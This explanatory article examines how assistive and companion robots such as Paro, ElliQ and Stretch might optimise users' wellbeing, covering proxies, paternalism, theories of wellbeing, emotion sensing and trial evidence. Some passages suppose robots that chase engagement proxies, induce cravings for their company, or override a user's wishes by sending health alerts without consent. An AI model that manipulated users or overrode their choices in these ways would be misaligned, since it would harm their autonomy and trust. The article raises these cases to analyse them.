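# Wellbeing Optimisation and Paternalism in Assistive and Companion Robots

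## What are assistive and companion robots, and how would one optimise wellbeing?

Assistive robots help people at home and in care with physical or cognitive tasks, such as fetching, feeding, moving or remembering medicine. Companion robots provide company and emotional support through a continuing relationship with the user. The two types overlap a good deal, since a robot that chats with its user can also remind them to take a pill. Demand for both is growing as populations age. ABC News reported in *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) that the oldest American baby boomers turn 80 in 2026 while the United States runs short of home care aides.

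Makers of these robots commonly promise that they will improve users' lives. Wellbeing is how well a person's life is going for that person. A robot optimises wellbeing when it chooses actions because its software predicts that they will raise a measure or estimate of the user's wellbeing. It is an open question whether a robot could do this without harming the user or anyone else, what it should do when the user wants something that looks bad for them, and whether it may ever override the user.

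### The robots, and what people have at home in 2026

*On Healthcare Robots* (Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch, 2021) divides assistive robots into socially assistive ones, which work mainly through interaction, and physically assistive ones, which help with bodily tasks.

The best-known social robot in care is Paro, a furry mechanical baby seal from Japan. It weighs about 2.7 kg and has sensors for light, sound, touch and balance. It is meant to produce "pleasure and relaxation", according to BBVA OpenMind's *Life Innovation with Therapeutic Robot, Paro*. The designers chose a seal after testing a robotic cat, because people compared the cat unfavourably with real cats, but few knew how a seal should behave. Hospitals and care facilities in about 30 countries have used Paro, and the US Food and Drug Administration certified it as a "biofeedback medical device", according to Robots Guide.

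ElliQ, made by the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, is a talking tabletop robot. It cannot move about, but its lamp-like head swivels and lights up during conversation. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024), which company staff co-wrote, lists its activities as conversation, music, video calls, cognitive games, wellbeing surveys and health reminders. The paper classes ElliQ as a consumer device with no medical purpose.

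A mobile robot can go to the person it helps. Stretch 4, made by the American firm Hello Robot, is a plain-looking wheeled robot with an extending arm. A university laboratory is piloting one in the home of Brenda and Brian Marquis in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash, and as ABC News describes it, the robot's main job is to prompt him. Several times a day it rolls out of the hallway and asks him, for example, whether he wants to exercise. If he says yes, its screen plays a workout video. It also reminds him to eat lunch and drink water.

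Feeding and mobility aids work closest to the user's body. BBVA OpenMind cites robotic wheelchairs, which help older people get around outdoors, and HAL, a robotic suit that adds to the wearer's strength. Feeding robots can give a disabled person more privacy at meals. Fosch-Villaronga and Drukarch fear that regulators will overlook this benefit if they assume that robots always dehumanise care.

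Few of these machines are common in private homes. Apart from robotic vacuum cleaners, the nearest thing many older people have to a robot carer is a smart speaker. New York State has gone further than most places, and simpler robots have spread more easily there. Officials have handed out more than 40,000 robotic pets and placed 900 units of ElliQ, a far more complex talking robot, according to CBS News' *AI, robotic companions helping senior New Yorkers feel less lonely*.

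Humanoid robots for housework are at an earlier stage. The American company 1X sells a humanoid called NEO for $20,000, or $499 a month, and plans its first US deliveries for 2026, as Market Business News reported in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Early owners will get a robot that does only basic chores unaided. For harder chores, they can book a session in which a 1X employee steers it remotely through a virtual-reality headset. In one early press trial, a person steered NEO throughout, but it still took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher, according to SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech report.

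Its rival Figure announced in September 2026 that its robots had completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never entered. The tasks were making beds, folding towels and tidying living rooms. Gulf News noted in *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* that these are company figures without independent review. Figure has no household product on sale. A 44% failure rate would be tiresome in these chores, but it would be dangerous if the robots handled medicine.

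### How an objective becomes an action

Engineers used to steer robots by remote control or program their movements step by step. They can now give a robot a goal and let it work out the steps, as Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* describes. The choice of goal then matters more, because nobody has checked each movement in advance.

A goal-directed robot needs three ingredients. It needs an objective, which is a rule that scores outcomes. It needs an estimate of how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action. And it needs a way of choosing, usually by taking the action with the highest expected score:

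expected score of an action = sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × score of the outcome)

Suppose a tabletop robot can suggest a glass of water, suggest a video call to the user's daughter, or stay quiet. It estimates a 60% chance that the user will accept the water and a 30% chance that she will accept the call (both numbers are invented). If its objective awards one point for each completed task, the expected scores are 0.6 for the water, 0.3 for the call and 0 for staying quiet, so the robot suggests water.

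With the same estimates, a different objective can change what the robot suggests. If a call is worth 5 points to this woman, water is worth only 0.5 because she has already drunk plenty, and every interruption subtracts 0.4, then the water scores 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.1 and the call scores 0.3 × 5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so the robot suggests the call. If a friend is visiting and an interruption subtracts 2 points, both suggestions score below zero and the robot should stay quiet. The robot predicts her responses equally well in all three cases, but its behaviour differs because somebody has written a different account of what is good for her in each.

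ElliQ works broadly this way. Intuition Robotics describes an algorithm with several goals, each with tasks such as hydration or cognitive training, and the algorithm is "rewarded" when the user completes them. It also keeps a running score of the user's estimated emotional state and availability. The company's *Proactivity 101* (2019) explains how the suggestions adapt. If the user wants to stay in touch with family and has not done so for some time, ElliQ may offer a video call. It then adjusts its approach according to how the user responds and whether the activity brought them closer to the goal.

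Timing depends on a separate calculation. Dor Skuler, the company's chief executive, told Wessling (2025), in *Emotional intelligence is ElliQ's core strength, says Intuition Robotics*, that many signals feed a "confidence score", which determines how boldly the robot interrupts. It may turn to the user and start talking or, more mildly, show something on its screen or switch on a light. Skuler estimates that the robot starts about 60% of all interactions. It therefore makes many choices about how the user's time is spent, and Broadbent and colleagues acknowledge that some users have found the prompting annoying.

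### Good for users, trained on a proxy, or maximising wellbeing

People conflate three different claims when they call a robot good for wellbeing. The weakest is that the robot helps its owner. An armchair can do that too, though nothing in it represents its owner's wellbeing.

A stronger claim is that the robot pursues a proxy, an observable stand-in for wellbeing such as a questionnaire score, a smile or minutes spent in conversation. Such a robot will tend to raise the proxy whether or not the user's life improves. The strongest claim is that the robot maximises wellbeing itself. To do this, the robot would need a correct account of what makes this particular person's life go well, reliable estimates of how each action affects their wellbeing, and a rule for choosing the best action.

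Paro fits the first description. According to a brochure from PARO Robots, it distinguishes stroking from hitting and responds positively or negatively. Its behaviour also varies with the time of day. None of this requires Paro to estimate how the patient's life is going. Staff make that judgement when they decide who should hold the seal and for how long. However, the control software is proprietary, so outsiders cannot check exactly what it does. Stretch 4 in the Marquis home seems similar, since a person can decide that Brian should drink more water and the robot delivers the reminder. The makers of NEO and Figure's humanoid present them as machines for chores, and people can judge whether a chore is done by looking at the result, such as a folded towel.

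ElliQ is the clearest case of a proxy. Its algorithm is rewarded for completed tasks, such as drinking a glass of water or finishing a memory game, which are fairly weak evidence that a life is going well. The role of engagement is less clear. Intuition Robotics writes that ElliQ picks the interaction most likely to "delight and activate", which builds "ongoing engagement". Broadbent and colleagues add that one can classify a user's "trust" in the robot by the frequency, variety, consistency and depth of her interactions with it. By that measure, a person who talks to ElliQ all day because nobody else calls would be classified as highly trusting. Neither source gives the weights on the different goals or states whether engagement earns a separate reward. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models*, a paper by independent researchers,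 also notes that it is unclear how ElliQ learns from its users, because the software is proprietary.

Accounts also differ on who sets ElliQ's goals. In his interview with Wessling, Skuler presented them as the user's own. The company's website adds the care team and Intuition Robotics' own staff, who follow "principles of healthy aging". A newsletter item, *ElliQ expands into proactive care with new AI health agent*, includes clinicians and families as well, all "guided by user consent". A robot that reminds a woman to stretch helps her keep a resolution if she chose the stretches herself, but if her doctor or daughter chose them, it serves somebody else's view of what she ought to do.

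One maker, co-founded by the former head of iRobot, rejects engagement as a measure of success. Its prototype, the Familiar, is a furry, pet-like robot that should go on sale in 2027. When someone has sat disengaged for a long time, it comes over and invites them to get up. Ira Renfrew, another co-founder, says in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* (Banino, 2026) that the "honest measure" of success is whether owners end up more connected to their lives, however much or little time they spend with the machine. This is closer to wellbeing than a count of conversations. But Renfrew did not explain how anyone would measure connection to one's life, so for now the statement is better read as the company's hope than as the robot's objective. No maker has shown that its robot belongs in the strongest category.

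### María and Matthew

Even if a robot had a good measure of wellbeing, people would disagree about how to use the robot. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024) describe such a case in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*. María, an older woman who lives alone, has had a stroke that left her with poor memory, vision and balance, and she is at risk of another. She refuses visits from a nurse and will not move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away, offers her a social robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María dislikes the idea. She wants to keep her independence and says she can look after herself.

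María's case illustrates several terms used in debates about these robots. Her stated preference is what she says she wants, in this case no nurse and no alerts. Her autonomy is her ability and right to run her life by her own values. (Engineers also call a robot "autonomous" when it acts unaided, but "automation" is a clearer word for that.) Paternalism is interference with a person's choices, without their consent, for their own good. On Ghosh and colleagues' view, the robot's mere presence would be paternalistic if Matthew imposed it, and so would each alert it sent without María's consent. A third party is anyone other than the user who is affected by the robot's actions, such as Matthew. A neighbour who drops in for coffee is also a third party, and she is a bystander too because she shares the room with the robot.

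María's wish seems to conflict with her benefit, since an alert after a second stroke could bring help in time to save her life. A robot that scored outcomes by how quickly she got treatment would send alerts readily, while one that followed her stated preference would send none. But going without alerts could also benefit her. The emergency may never come, whereas she would be observed every day, and independence may be a large part of what makes her life go well by her own standards. To weigh these benefits, the robot would need a value for María's privacy, which no sensor can measure.

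María and the robot may also come into conflict. Suppose she freely accepts it for company and later finds that it reports her falls. If she tells it to stop, her instruction conflicts with the goal of protecting her health. Ghosh and colleagues ask whether, and to what degree, paternalistic behaviour would be acceptable from a robot she had agreed to have, but they leave the question open. The conflict is more serious when the user depends physically on the robot. María could cover a tabletop robot with a towel, but a person who relies on a robotic wheelchair to move is much less able to refuse. Ghosh and colleagues single out such wheelchairs for their high capacity to override what a user wants.

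The conflict between María and Matthew would remain even if the robot did exactly as it was told, because they would give it different instructions. The alerts would ease Matthew's worry but reduce María's privacy. Ghosh and colleagues ask whether he is overprotecting her out of prejudice about her new impairments, and whether he should instead leave her alone at the risk of another stroke. They recommend that mother and son decide together whether to have the robot and what it should do, but admit that the two may never agree.

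Requiring the user's consent would help María only if someone asked her specifically whether Matthew should get a message each time she falls. In the ElliQ programmes that Broadbent and colleagues describe, users consented through the privacy policy and terms of service to having their data gathered and shared with partners. María might well accept similar terms for the music and conversation without anyone having asked her about the messages to Matthew.

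## What is wellbeing, and can a robot measure it?

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life like María's go well. Psychologists and engineers develop the instruments for finding out whether it is going well, and each instrument fits some philosophers' accounts better than others.

Robotics researchers often define wellbeing more narrowly than philosophers do. *Welfare*, from the HRI Value Compass, an online guide to values in human-robot interaction, limits wellbeing to mental matters such as comfort and psychological stability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* leaves open whether anything besides a person's state of mind counts. Most philosophical accounts of wellbeing appeal to pleasure, satisfied desires or a list of objective goods.

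### Pleasure and the experience machine

Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. For Jeremy Bentham, who gave the view its simplest modern form, the value of an experience depends on how intense it is and how long it lasts. A hedonist's robot would therefore try to maximise this quantity:

sum, over all the moments of the user's life, of (intensity of pleasure − intensity of pain) × duration

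Suppose a retired teacher spends his afternoons writing a memoir, which frustrates him more than it pleases him, and would mildly enjoy watching quiz shows instead. If the quiz shows would give him a higher balance of pleasure over pain, a robot designed to maximise that balance should steer him towards the television. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme case. On Bentham's view, an oyster's faintly pleasant life would be better than eighty years of rich human life if it lasted long enough. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid such results by ranking some pleasures as higher in quality than others. Critics reply that if a pleasure's nobility adds to its value, pleasantness is not the only thing that matters.

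The best-known objection to hedonism comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick. In 1974 he imagined a machine that could give a person whatever experiences she liked, such as writing a great novel, for the rest of her life. She would not know that she was on the machine, and it would never break down. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake. The argument runs roughly as follows:

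1. If hedonism is true, a life on the machine is better for a person than a real life with less pleasure.
2. Most reasonable people prefer the real life, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others.
3. The best explanation is that reality matters to them for its own sake.
4. So pleasure is not the only thing that makes a life go well, and hedonism is false.

*Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls, 2018) states the second and third premises in almost these terms. The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that what people value for its own sake is a good guide to what benefits them.

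Most recent criticism attacks the third premise. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are, explains the refusal better than a love of reality does. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this idea by reversing the thought experiment. He asked students to imagine that their lives so far had been a simulation and say whether they wanted to unplug. In one version they would wake up in a maximum-security prison, in another as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, and in a third he did not describe their real lives at all. Many preferred to stay, although most should have unplugged if reality mattered so much to them. In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still takes such results as evidence that status quo bias and risk aversion influence the choice. *Our Intuitions about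 the Experience Machine* lists other suspected distortions, including doubts that the machine would work and reluctance to abandon loved ones.

De Brigard's groups had only 24 students each, and critics doubt that people answering a survey can think as they would if they really faced the decision. Even if he is right, he has only removed an argument against hedonism, and pleasure could still be one good among several. The dispute matters for companion robots because a user may be happier when she believes her robot cares about her. A hedonist would count all of this happiness, while Nozick would ask whether the belief was true.

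### Satisfied desires

Desire theorists can explain what is wrong with the machine. A novelist wants to write a great book, and on the machine she only seems to write one, so her desire goes unsatisfied. Economists took up this kind of theory because they could infer people's preferences from their choices and rank those preferences, whereas pleasure is hidden and hard to compare. A robot built on this theory would try to satisfy as many of its user's desires as possible, giving more weight to the stronger ones.

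The simplest way to satisfy more desires is to create some that are easy to satisfy. The philosopher Derek Parfit described a drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong craving every morning, which the user can always satisfy because the drug is free and unlimited. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, taking up the drug improves a person's life. A companion robot that optimised wellbeing in this sense should therefore make its user crave its company every morning and then provide it.

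One remedy is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as a desire not to become an addict. But people's plans for their lives may rest on ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an orphan who grew up in a monastery and chooses to remain a monk because he has no idea what working as a cook or gardener would be like. Some philosophers therefore count only the desires that a person would have if she knew all the relevant facts. But a brilliant mathematician could know her options and still want above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass would then be the best life for her, and others think the case refutes the theory.

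A robot could not observe what María would want if she were fully informed. It would have to guess, and the guess could easily become an excuse for ignoring her. According to the encyclopedia, desire theories hold that a thing benefits a person only if she actually wants it. If Matthew says that the alerts would be good for his mother because she would want them if she understood strokes better, he is claiming that safety is good for her whether she wants it or not, and so is no longer relying on a desire theory.

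### Objective goods and capabilities

Objective list theories allow for claims like Matthew's. They hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, make a life better, and not only by bringing pleasure or satisfying desires. A robot guided by such a theory would have to maximise the goods on its list. If company is on the list, the robot should keep inviting neighbours to visit a man who is happy alone with his radio, however little he enjoys seeing them.

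Critics call such theories elitist. Some defenders respond that a good on the list benefits a person only if she also enjoys or wants it, so company would not benefit the man with the radio if he neither enjoys nor wants it. Others put autonomy on the list, so pestering him would count against his wellbeing. The encyclopedia also points out that a theory of wellbeing does not settle how to treat people. Someone can believe that company would be good for the man and that nobody may force it on him. In a robot, the second belief would have to appear as a limit on its actions, because a rule that only maximises the man's score would override it.

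The capability approach, which the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed, looks at what a person is able to do and be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, turn it into a formal model. They write

b = f(x; s, c)

where x stands for a person's resources, s for the conditions of the society she lives in, c for her own characteristics, and f for the way she uses what she has. The result, b, is a set of "functionings", meaning the things she actually does and is. Her freedom is the collection of all the different versions of b that she could reach by choosing other resources or other uses. A two-storey house, for example, provides safe shelter to a woman with strong legs. If her legs weaken, the same house no longer does, although she owns exactly what she owned before. A robot that helped her on the stairs would restore the option.

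London and Heidari argue that help should give people a basic minimum in each area of life and, beyond that, advance projects that matter to them. They warn that help which ignores those projects can turn into unjustified paternalism. A robot that instead simply maximised the number of options might push a tired woman through hours of exercise every day so that she could travel abroad, which she has no wish to do. London and Heidari say that they do not currently intend a computer to apply their model automatically.

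### Asking the user

A robot can ask its user how she is, using standard questions written by psychologists. The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items that measure how lonely and isolated people feel. A short version covers only how often a person lacks companionship, feels left out and feels isolated, and a robot could put it to its user every month or so. Unlike a count of visitors, the answers can distinguish a lonely woman from one who likes being alone. But people who are ashamed of loneliness may understate it, particularly if they expect a daughter or care manager to see the score. Someone who hears the same questions too often may also start to answer from habit.

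Depression questionnaires measure symptoms. The PHQ-9, which is common in general practice, covers nine symptoms over the previous two weeks and is scored from 0 to 27. Repeating it every day would add little, since each answer would cover mostly the same days as the last. The items include poor sleep, tiredness and changes in appetite, which in an 85-year-old may come from heart failure or a new medicine. The Geriatric Depression Scale reduces this problem by concentrating on mood and outlook. Both are screening tools, so a high score is a reason for a clinician to investigate. The PHQ-9 also includes a question about thoughts of self-harm, which a robot should not ask unless a person is ready to act on the answer. A low score is good news, but someone can have none of the symptoms and still find her life empty.

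Life-satisfaction ratings ask people to judge their lives as a whole, often on a scale from 0 to 10. Their great advantage is that the user decides what matters and how much. The ratings change slowly, so a few a year are enough, but they cannot show whether this morning's walk did any good. Passing moods and earlier questions can influence the answers. People also get used to bad circumstances. A woman who has not left her flat for a year may rate her life a 7 because she no longer expects to go out.

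Repeated mood prompts come closest to Bentham's sum. The robot asks the user several times a day how she feels at that moment, so she does not have to remember how she felt last week. But she may ignore the prompts when she is miserable or enjoying a visit, and the average will leave out some of her worst and best hours. The prompts can also reduce the pleasure they measure. Philosophers use the term "paradox of hedonism" for the idea that people get more pleasure from activities such as reading or playing games when they are not thinking about pleasure. A robot that keeps asking a woman whether she is enjoying her book will make it harder for her to enjoy it.

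### Reading faces and voices

Some users cannot answer questions reliably because they have dementia or a stroke has damaged their speech. Cameras and microphones may offer an alternative, as they can gather data all day without the user having to answer anything. The usefulness of this data depends on how closely people's expressions match their feelings.

In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) reviewed the evidence for a view many psychologists had held for decades, that each basic emotion has its own facial expression. The review covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance, but the link was weakly reliable because people often felt an emotion without making the expected face. There was also little evidence that the link was specific, since people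 made the same face for other reasons. *Microexpressions Are Not the Best Way to Catch a Liar* cites an experiment in which participants smiled during both a delightful task and a frustrating one.

A smile can predict happiness better than chance and still be of little use to a robot. Suppose a man is happy half the time, and smiles in 40% of his happy moments and 20% of his other moments. When he smiles, the probability that he is happy rises from 50% to 67%, so a robot that treats every smile as happiness will be wrong about one smile in three. When he does not smile, the probability falls only to 43%.

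Later work has not settled how strong the link is. *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) pooled earlier studies of the same six emotions. In the studies that measured complete expressions, the average co-occurrence was 0.13, where 1 would mean that the emotion always came with its predicted face. A published reply, *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), argues that the same data show a substantial association, up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both may be right, because a laboratory effect can be large for social psychology and still be too small for a robot that has to interpret one person's face at a particular moment.

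A much larger experiment supports this reading. In *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024) collected 45,231 webcam recordings of people reacting to 2,185 short videos and reporting what they felt. The researchers used the faces to predict the average feelings that each video produced. One person's face gave a correlation of only 0.26 in the United States and 0.14 in Japan, but averaging the faces of many viewers raised the correlations to 0.70 and 0.80. A home robot with one user cannot average over a crowd. It might average over many days of that user's expressions, but the study did not test that. The results may also overstate how well faces predict feelings, since the researchers told participants to use their faces expressively, and the lead author works at Hume AI, a company that develops emotion-recognition software.

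Participants in that study were in their thirties on average, while many users of care robots are over 80. Sato and Saito (2024), in *Weak subjective–facial coherence as a possible emotional coping in older adults*, found only three studies that compared how well faces match feelings in older and younger adults. In two, the match was weaker in older people, who for instance frowned less consistently at films they found unpleasant. The third found no difference, but its participants reported how stirred up they felt, not how pleasant the feeling was. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that software trained on younger faces may be less accurate for the people who most often have these robots. Parkinson's disease, which stiffens the face, would add to the error.

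Accuracy also varies between emotions. In research on a computer tutor, *Lessons Learned and Future Directions of MetaTutor* reports that face-reading software agreed with students' reports 84% of the time for happiness but only 7% for surprise. Skin conductance, a measure of sweating, agreed with the students' reports 41% of the time.

Voice software can measure features such as pitch, loudness, speed and pauses whenever the user speaks. It tends to be better at detecting agitation than at telling whether the agitation is pleasant, since both delight and anger can make people loud and fast. A cold, a stroke or background television can cause errors. The software also gets no voice data from a silent user, although silence may be one of the most important signs.

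### Activity and sleep

Wristbands, bed sensors and motion detectors can record movement day and night. They are good at showing changes in routine, for example that a man who used to go into the kitchen six times a day now goes twice. He may be ill or depressed, or his daughter may have started bringing him meals. Wristbands that infer sleep from stillness count some of his time lying awake as sleep, and a motion detector may mistake a visitor for him. None of these devices records how he feels about his day. On an objective list theory that includes health, the data may be direct evidence of one part of wellbeing. A hedonist would treat them as rather weak clues to his mood.

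### Why the weights are a value judgement

Since every measure has gaps, a designer might combine several into a single score, but someone then has to decide how much each measure counts. Suppose a robot can either put on a woman's favourite films for the afternoon or encourage her to walk to a lunch club, which she finds a bit of an effort. The table shows the changes the robot predicts on three scales (the numbers are invented).

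| | Mood | Health | Social contact | Score if mood counts for 60% and the others 20% each | Score if mood counts for 20% and the others 40% each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | +4 | −1 | 0 | 2.2 | 0.4 |
| Lunch club | −1 | +2 | +3 | 0.4 | 1.8 |

The robot puts on a film with the first set of weights and suggests the lunch club with the second. If health and social contact share the remaining weight equally, the choice changes when mood counts for 37.5%. As with the glass of water and the video call, the predictions stay the same, so better sensors would not help. The disagreement is over how much an enjoyable afternoon matters compared with exercise and company, which is close to the disagreement between hedonists and objective list theorists.

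Equal weights would not be neutral either, since they imply that one point of mood is worth one point of health. If the designer measured mood out of 100 instead of 10 and kept the same weights, mood would count ten times as much. A robot could learn the weights from the woman's own choices, but that would assume that her choices show what is good for her, which is what desire theorists and their opponents disagree about. A simple sum of scores over time also ignores their order, although some philosophers think that a life which starts badly and improves is better than one which starts well and declines, even if the totals are equal.

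London and Heidari object to using a single score at all, because doing so assumes that every part of a person's life has a value on one scale and that it is fine to trade any part for any other. Their approach entitles each person to a minimum in each area of life. If the woman's health were already at the minimum, the robot would have to rule out the film afternoon however much she enjoyed it. This prevents some bad trades, but somebody still has to decide where the minimum lies, and above it the robot has to choose between films and lunch.

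### IEEE 7010

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that sets technical standards, has published a method for assessing how AI products affect wellbeing. IEEE (2020) lists it as an active standard under the number 7010-2020. Schiff, Ayesh and colleagues (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, who belonged to the working group that wrote it, describe five activities. Applied to a companion robot, they would go roughly like this:

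1. The maker works out what the robot does and whom it might affect, and interviews users and other people, such as family and care staff.
2. It chooses indicators of wellbeing and sets them out on a dashboard, with the source of each one and the reason for choosing it.
3. It collects data before people get the robot and again over time, and also from similar people, for comparison.
4. It analyses the results and uses them to improve the robot.
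5. It repeats the process as it learns more.

The indicators come from twelve domains: affect (roughly, mood), community, culture, education, economy, environment, human settlements, health, government, psychological wellbeing, satisfaction with life, and work. A maker who followed the method could not rely only on counting smiles and minutes of conversation. The comparison group is especially valuable, because an 84-year-old's health may decline over a year whatever her robot does. Schiff and colleagues admit that it is still hard to show that a product caused a change. They also warn that the data, which may include facial expressions and health readings, are highly sensitive, and IEEE 7010 is not a data protection standard.

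Makers do not have to follow the document, which IEEE classes as a "recommended practice", a weaker category than a full standard. Schiff and colleagues knew of no examples of its use when they wrote. The method works at the level of a product, over months, so it would not give a robot an objective to pursue from minute to minute. Schiff and colleagues also do not describe any rule for weighing one domain against another. If a year of data showed that users were happier but saw less of their neighbours, the dashboard would display both changes, and the maker would have to decide whether the robot had benefited them overall.

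## Do companion robots make their users better off?

A good trial of a companion robot, like an assessment under IEEE 7010, needs a comparison group. Researchers usually decide at random who gets the robot, and they often report the result as an effect size:

effect size = (average change with the robot − average change without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. In the largest trial of Paro, residents averaged about 30 on an agitation questionnaire that runs from 14 to 70, with a standard deviation of about 10. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations would therefore be about 2 points. Researchers conventionally call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

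### Paro and the same seal switched off

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports this trial, which involved 415 residents with dementia, aged about 85 on average, in 28 care homes around Brisbane. The researchers randomly assigned whole homes because residents of the same home might have come across each other's robots. In nine homes, residents spent 15 minutes with Paro three afternoons a week for ten weeks. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features had been disabled. The remaining nine homes continued their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal, repeated a fixed introduction and left, so the assistant's cheerfulness could not account for the results.

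The switched-off seal makes this trial especially useful because it separates the effect of the robotics from the effect of having something soft to hold. Research assistants filmed the residents, and coders timed how long each resident showed states such as pleasure, anger and agitation. Care staff also filled in the agitation questionnaire, which covered the previous two weeks.

Residents looked at Paro for longer than at the switched-off seal (an effect of 0.61) and engaged with it more in speech (0.29). But the two groups did not differ significantly in pleasure, agitation or any other mood, so chance could easily explain the gaps between them. Compared with usual care, Paro produced slightly more pleasure (0.20) and slightly less agitation, as seen on film (0.12). The switched-off seal did not significantly beat usual care on either measure. These results do not establish that the robotics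 caused the extra pleasure, because the proper test of that is the direct comparison between the two seals, which was inconclusive.

The staff questionnaire showed no significant difference between any of the groups. Paro may calm a resident a little while she is holding it but have no effect on the rest of her week. The questionnaire result was also imprecise, as it was compatible with Paro lowering agitation by almost 6 points compared with usual care, which would be well worth having, or raising it by 2.

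Among the smaller findings, residents with Paro showed slightly more anger than those in usual care in weeks 1 and 5 (0.20 and 0.26), although the difference was no longer significant by week 10. Both seals also seemed to reduce the time residents showed no emotion, but the group with the switched-off seal had differed from usual care by about as much before the sessions began. The researchers made dozens of comparisons, so a few would probably look significant by chance.

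A hedonist could say that the robot seal Paro slightly increased residents' pleasure for 45 minutes a week. Paro did better than a soft toy on engagement, which is at best a proxy for wellbeing. A resident may gaze at the seal because it delights her or because she is trying to work out what it is.

### Pooling the trials

Kim and Jeon (2026), in *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies*, searched for randomised trials up to April 2026 and found 34, with 2,476 participants in all. The trials cover robotic pets and humanoids. Some participants were children in hospital or with autism, so the averages do not describe older people alone. The table gives results for the outcomes most relevant to older users. Positive numbers favour the robots.

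| Outcome | Trials (people) | Average effect, with 95% confidence interval | Likely range of the effect in a new setting | Certainty of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuropsychiatric symptoms | 6 (650) | 0.44 (0.03 to 0.84) | −0.42 to 1.30 | Low |
| Agitation | 4 (484) | 0.32 (−0.07 to 0.71) | −0.26 to 0.89 | Very low |
| Depression | 7 (620) | 0.20 (−0.08 to 0.49) | −0.36 to 0.76 | Very low |
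| Quality of life | 5 (472) | 0.15 (−0.41 to 0.71) | −0.86 to 1.16 | Very low |
| Stress and pain | 6 (504) | 0.53 (−0.48 to 1.53) | −1.57 to 2.62 | Very low |
| Cognitive function | 4 (461) | 0.18 (−0.62 to 0.98) | −1.11 to 1.47 | Very low |

The confidence interval shows how uncertain the average is. The next column estimates what might happen in a particular care home, which matters more to a manager thinking of buying a robot. All six ranges in that column include zero, and most extend to effects that would be clearly harmful.

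Only the average for neuropsychiatric symptoms was statistically significant. These are the behavioural and psychological problems that often come with dementia, such as anxiety, apathy and delusions. Kim and Jeon recalculated this average six times, leaving out a different trial each time, and it was no longer significant in five of them. The abstract for one of the trials, by Petersen and colleagues, is also inconsistent, stating in one place that symptom scores rose with Paro and in another that stress and anxiety fell.

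No trial received the best rating for risk of bias, partly because researchers cannot hide from participants whether they are holding a robot. Kim and Jeon conclude that the evidence does not yet support the routine use of care robots.

The robots may still have a small but worthwhile benefit that most of these trials would have missed. The typical trial analysed only 62 people. With 31 in each group, a trial has the usual 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 0.7 standard deviations or larger. Apart from the Brisbane study, only Pollak and colleagues' trial, with 220 older people, had more than 200 participants. It detected no difference in depression, stress, frailty or cognitive function.

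The biggest effect on neuropsychiatric symptoms, 1.05, came from a four-month care-home trial of Joy for All, a much simpler robotic pet than Paro. Comparing effects across separate trials is risky, but this one gives no reason to think a more sophisticated robot brings a larger benefit. In one disappointing result, people with dementia who had sessions with Paro at a Spanish day centre did somewhat worse on quality of life than the comparison group (−0.27).

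*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, published in 2026, tested whether more time with Paro helps by assigning six group homes to one or three sessions a week for a month. Among 85 participants, symptoms improved more with three sessions, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers call the improvement "clinically meaningful" and attribute the lack of significance to the small sample. They may be right, but small samples can also produce large differences by chance. Because every participant spent some time with Paro, the trial could not show whether one session a week was better than none. Carers benefited more clearly, reporting less burden in the homes with three sessions.

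### Loneliness

Kim and Jeon did not pool results on loneliness, the main problem ElliQ is meant to address. *Wired for companionship*, a 2025 meta-analysis of robots for older people, did, and found a sizeable average reduction of 0.59 standard deviations across 19 studies. Eleven of those studies had no control group. In the other eight, the average reduction was larger, at 0.88, but the confidence interval ran from 1.71 almost down to zero. The effects also varied greatly between studies. If they follow a bell curve, the published estimate of that variation implies that robots would leave loneliness unchanged or make it worse in roughly one setting in five.

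The benefits of a companion robot can be modest when the comparison group also has something enjoyable to do. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarises an early New Zealand study in which 17 residents of a care facility spent two hours a week with the robot Paro for twelve weeks, while 17 others had crafts, films or bingo. Loneliness fell slightly more in the Paro group, and quality of life did not differ between the groups. Residents also touched and talked to Paro more than they did the facility's dog.

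### New York's figures for ElliQ

New York's Office for the Aging has given ElliQ free to more than 900 older people. They interact with it 41 times a day on average, and 88% say it has made a positive difference to their daily lives, according to Origo's *Már a nyugdíjasokat is behálózta a mesterséges intelligencia* (2026), a Hungarian press report.

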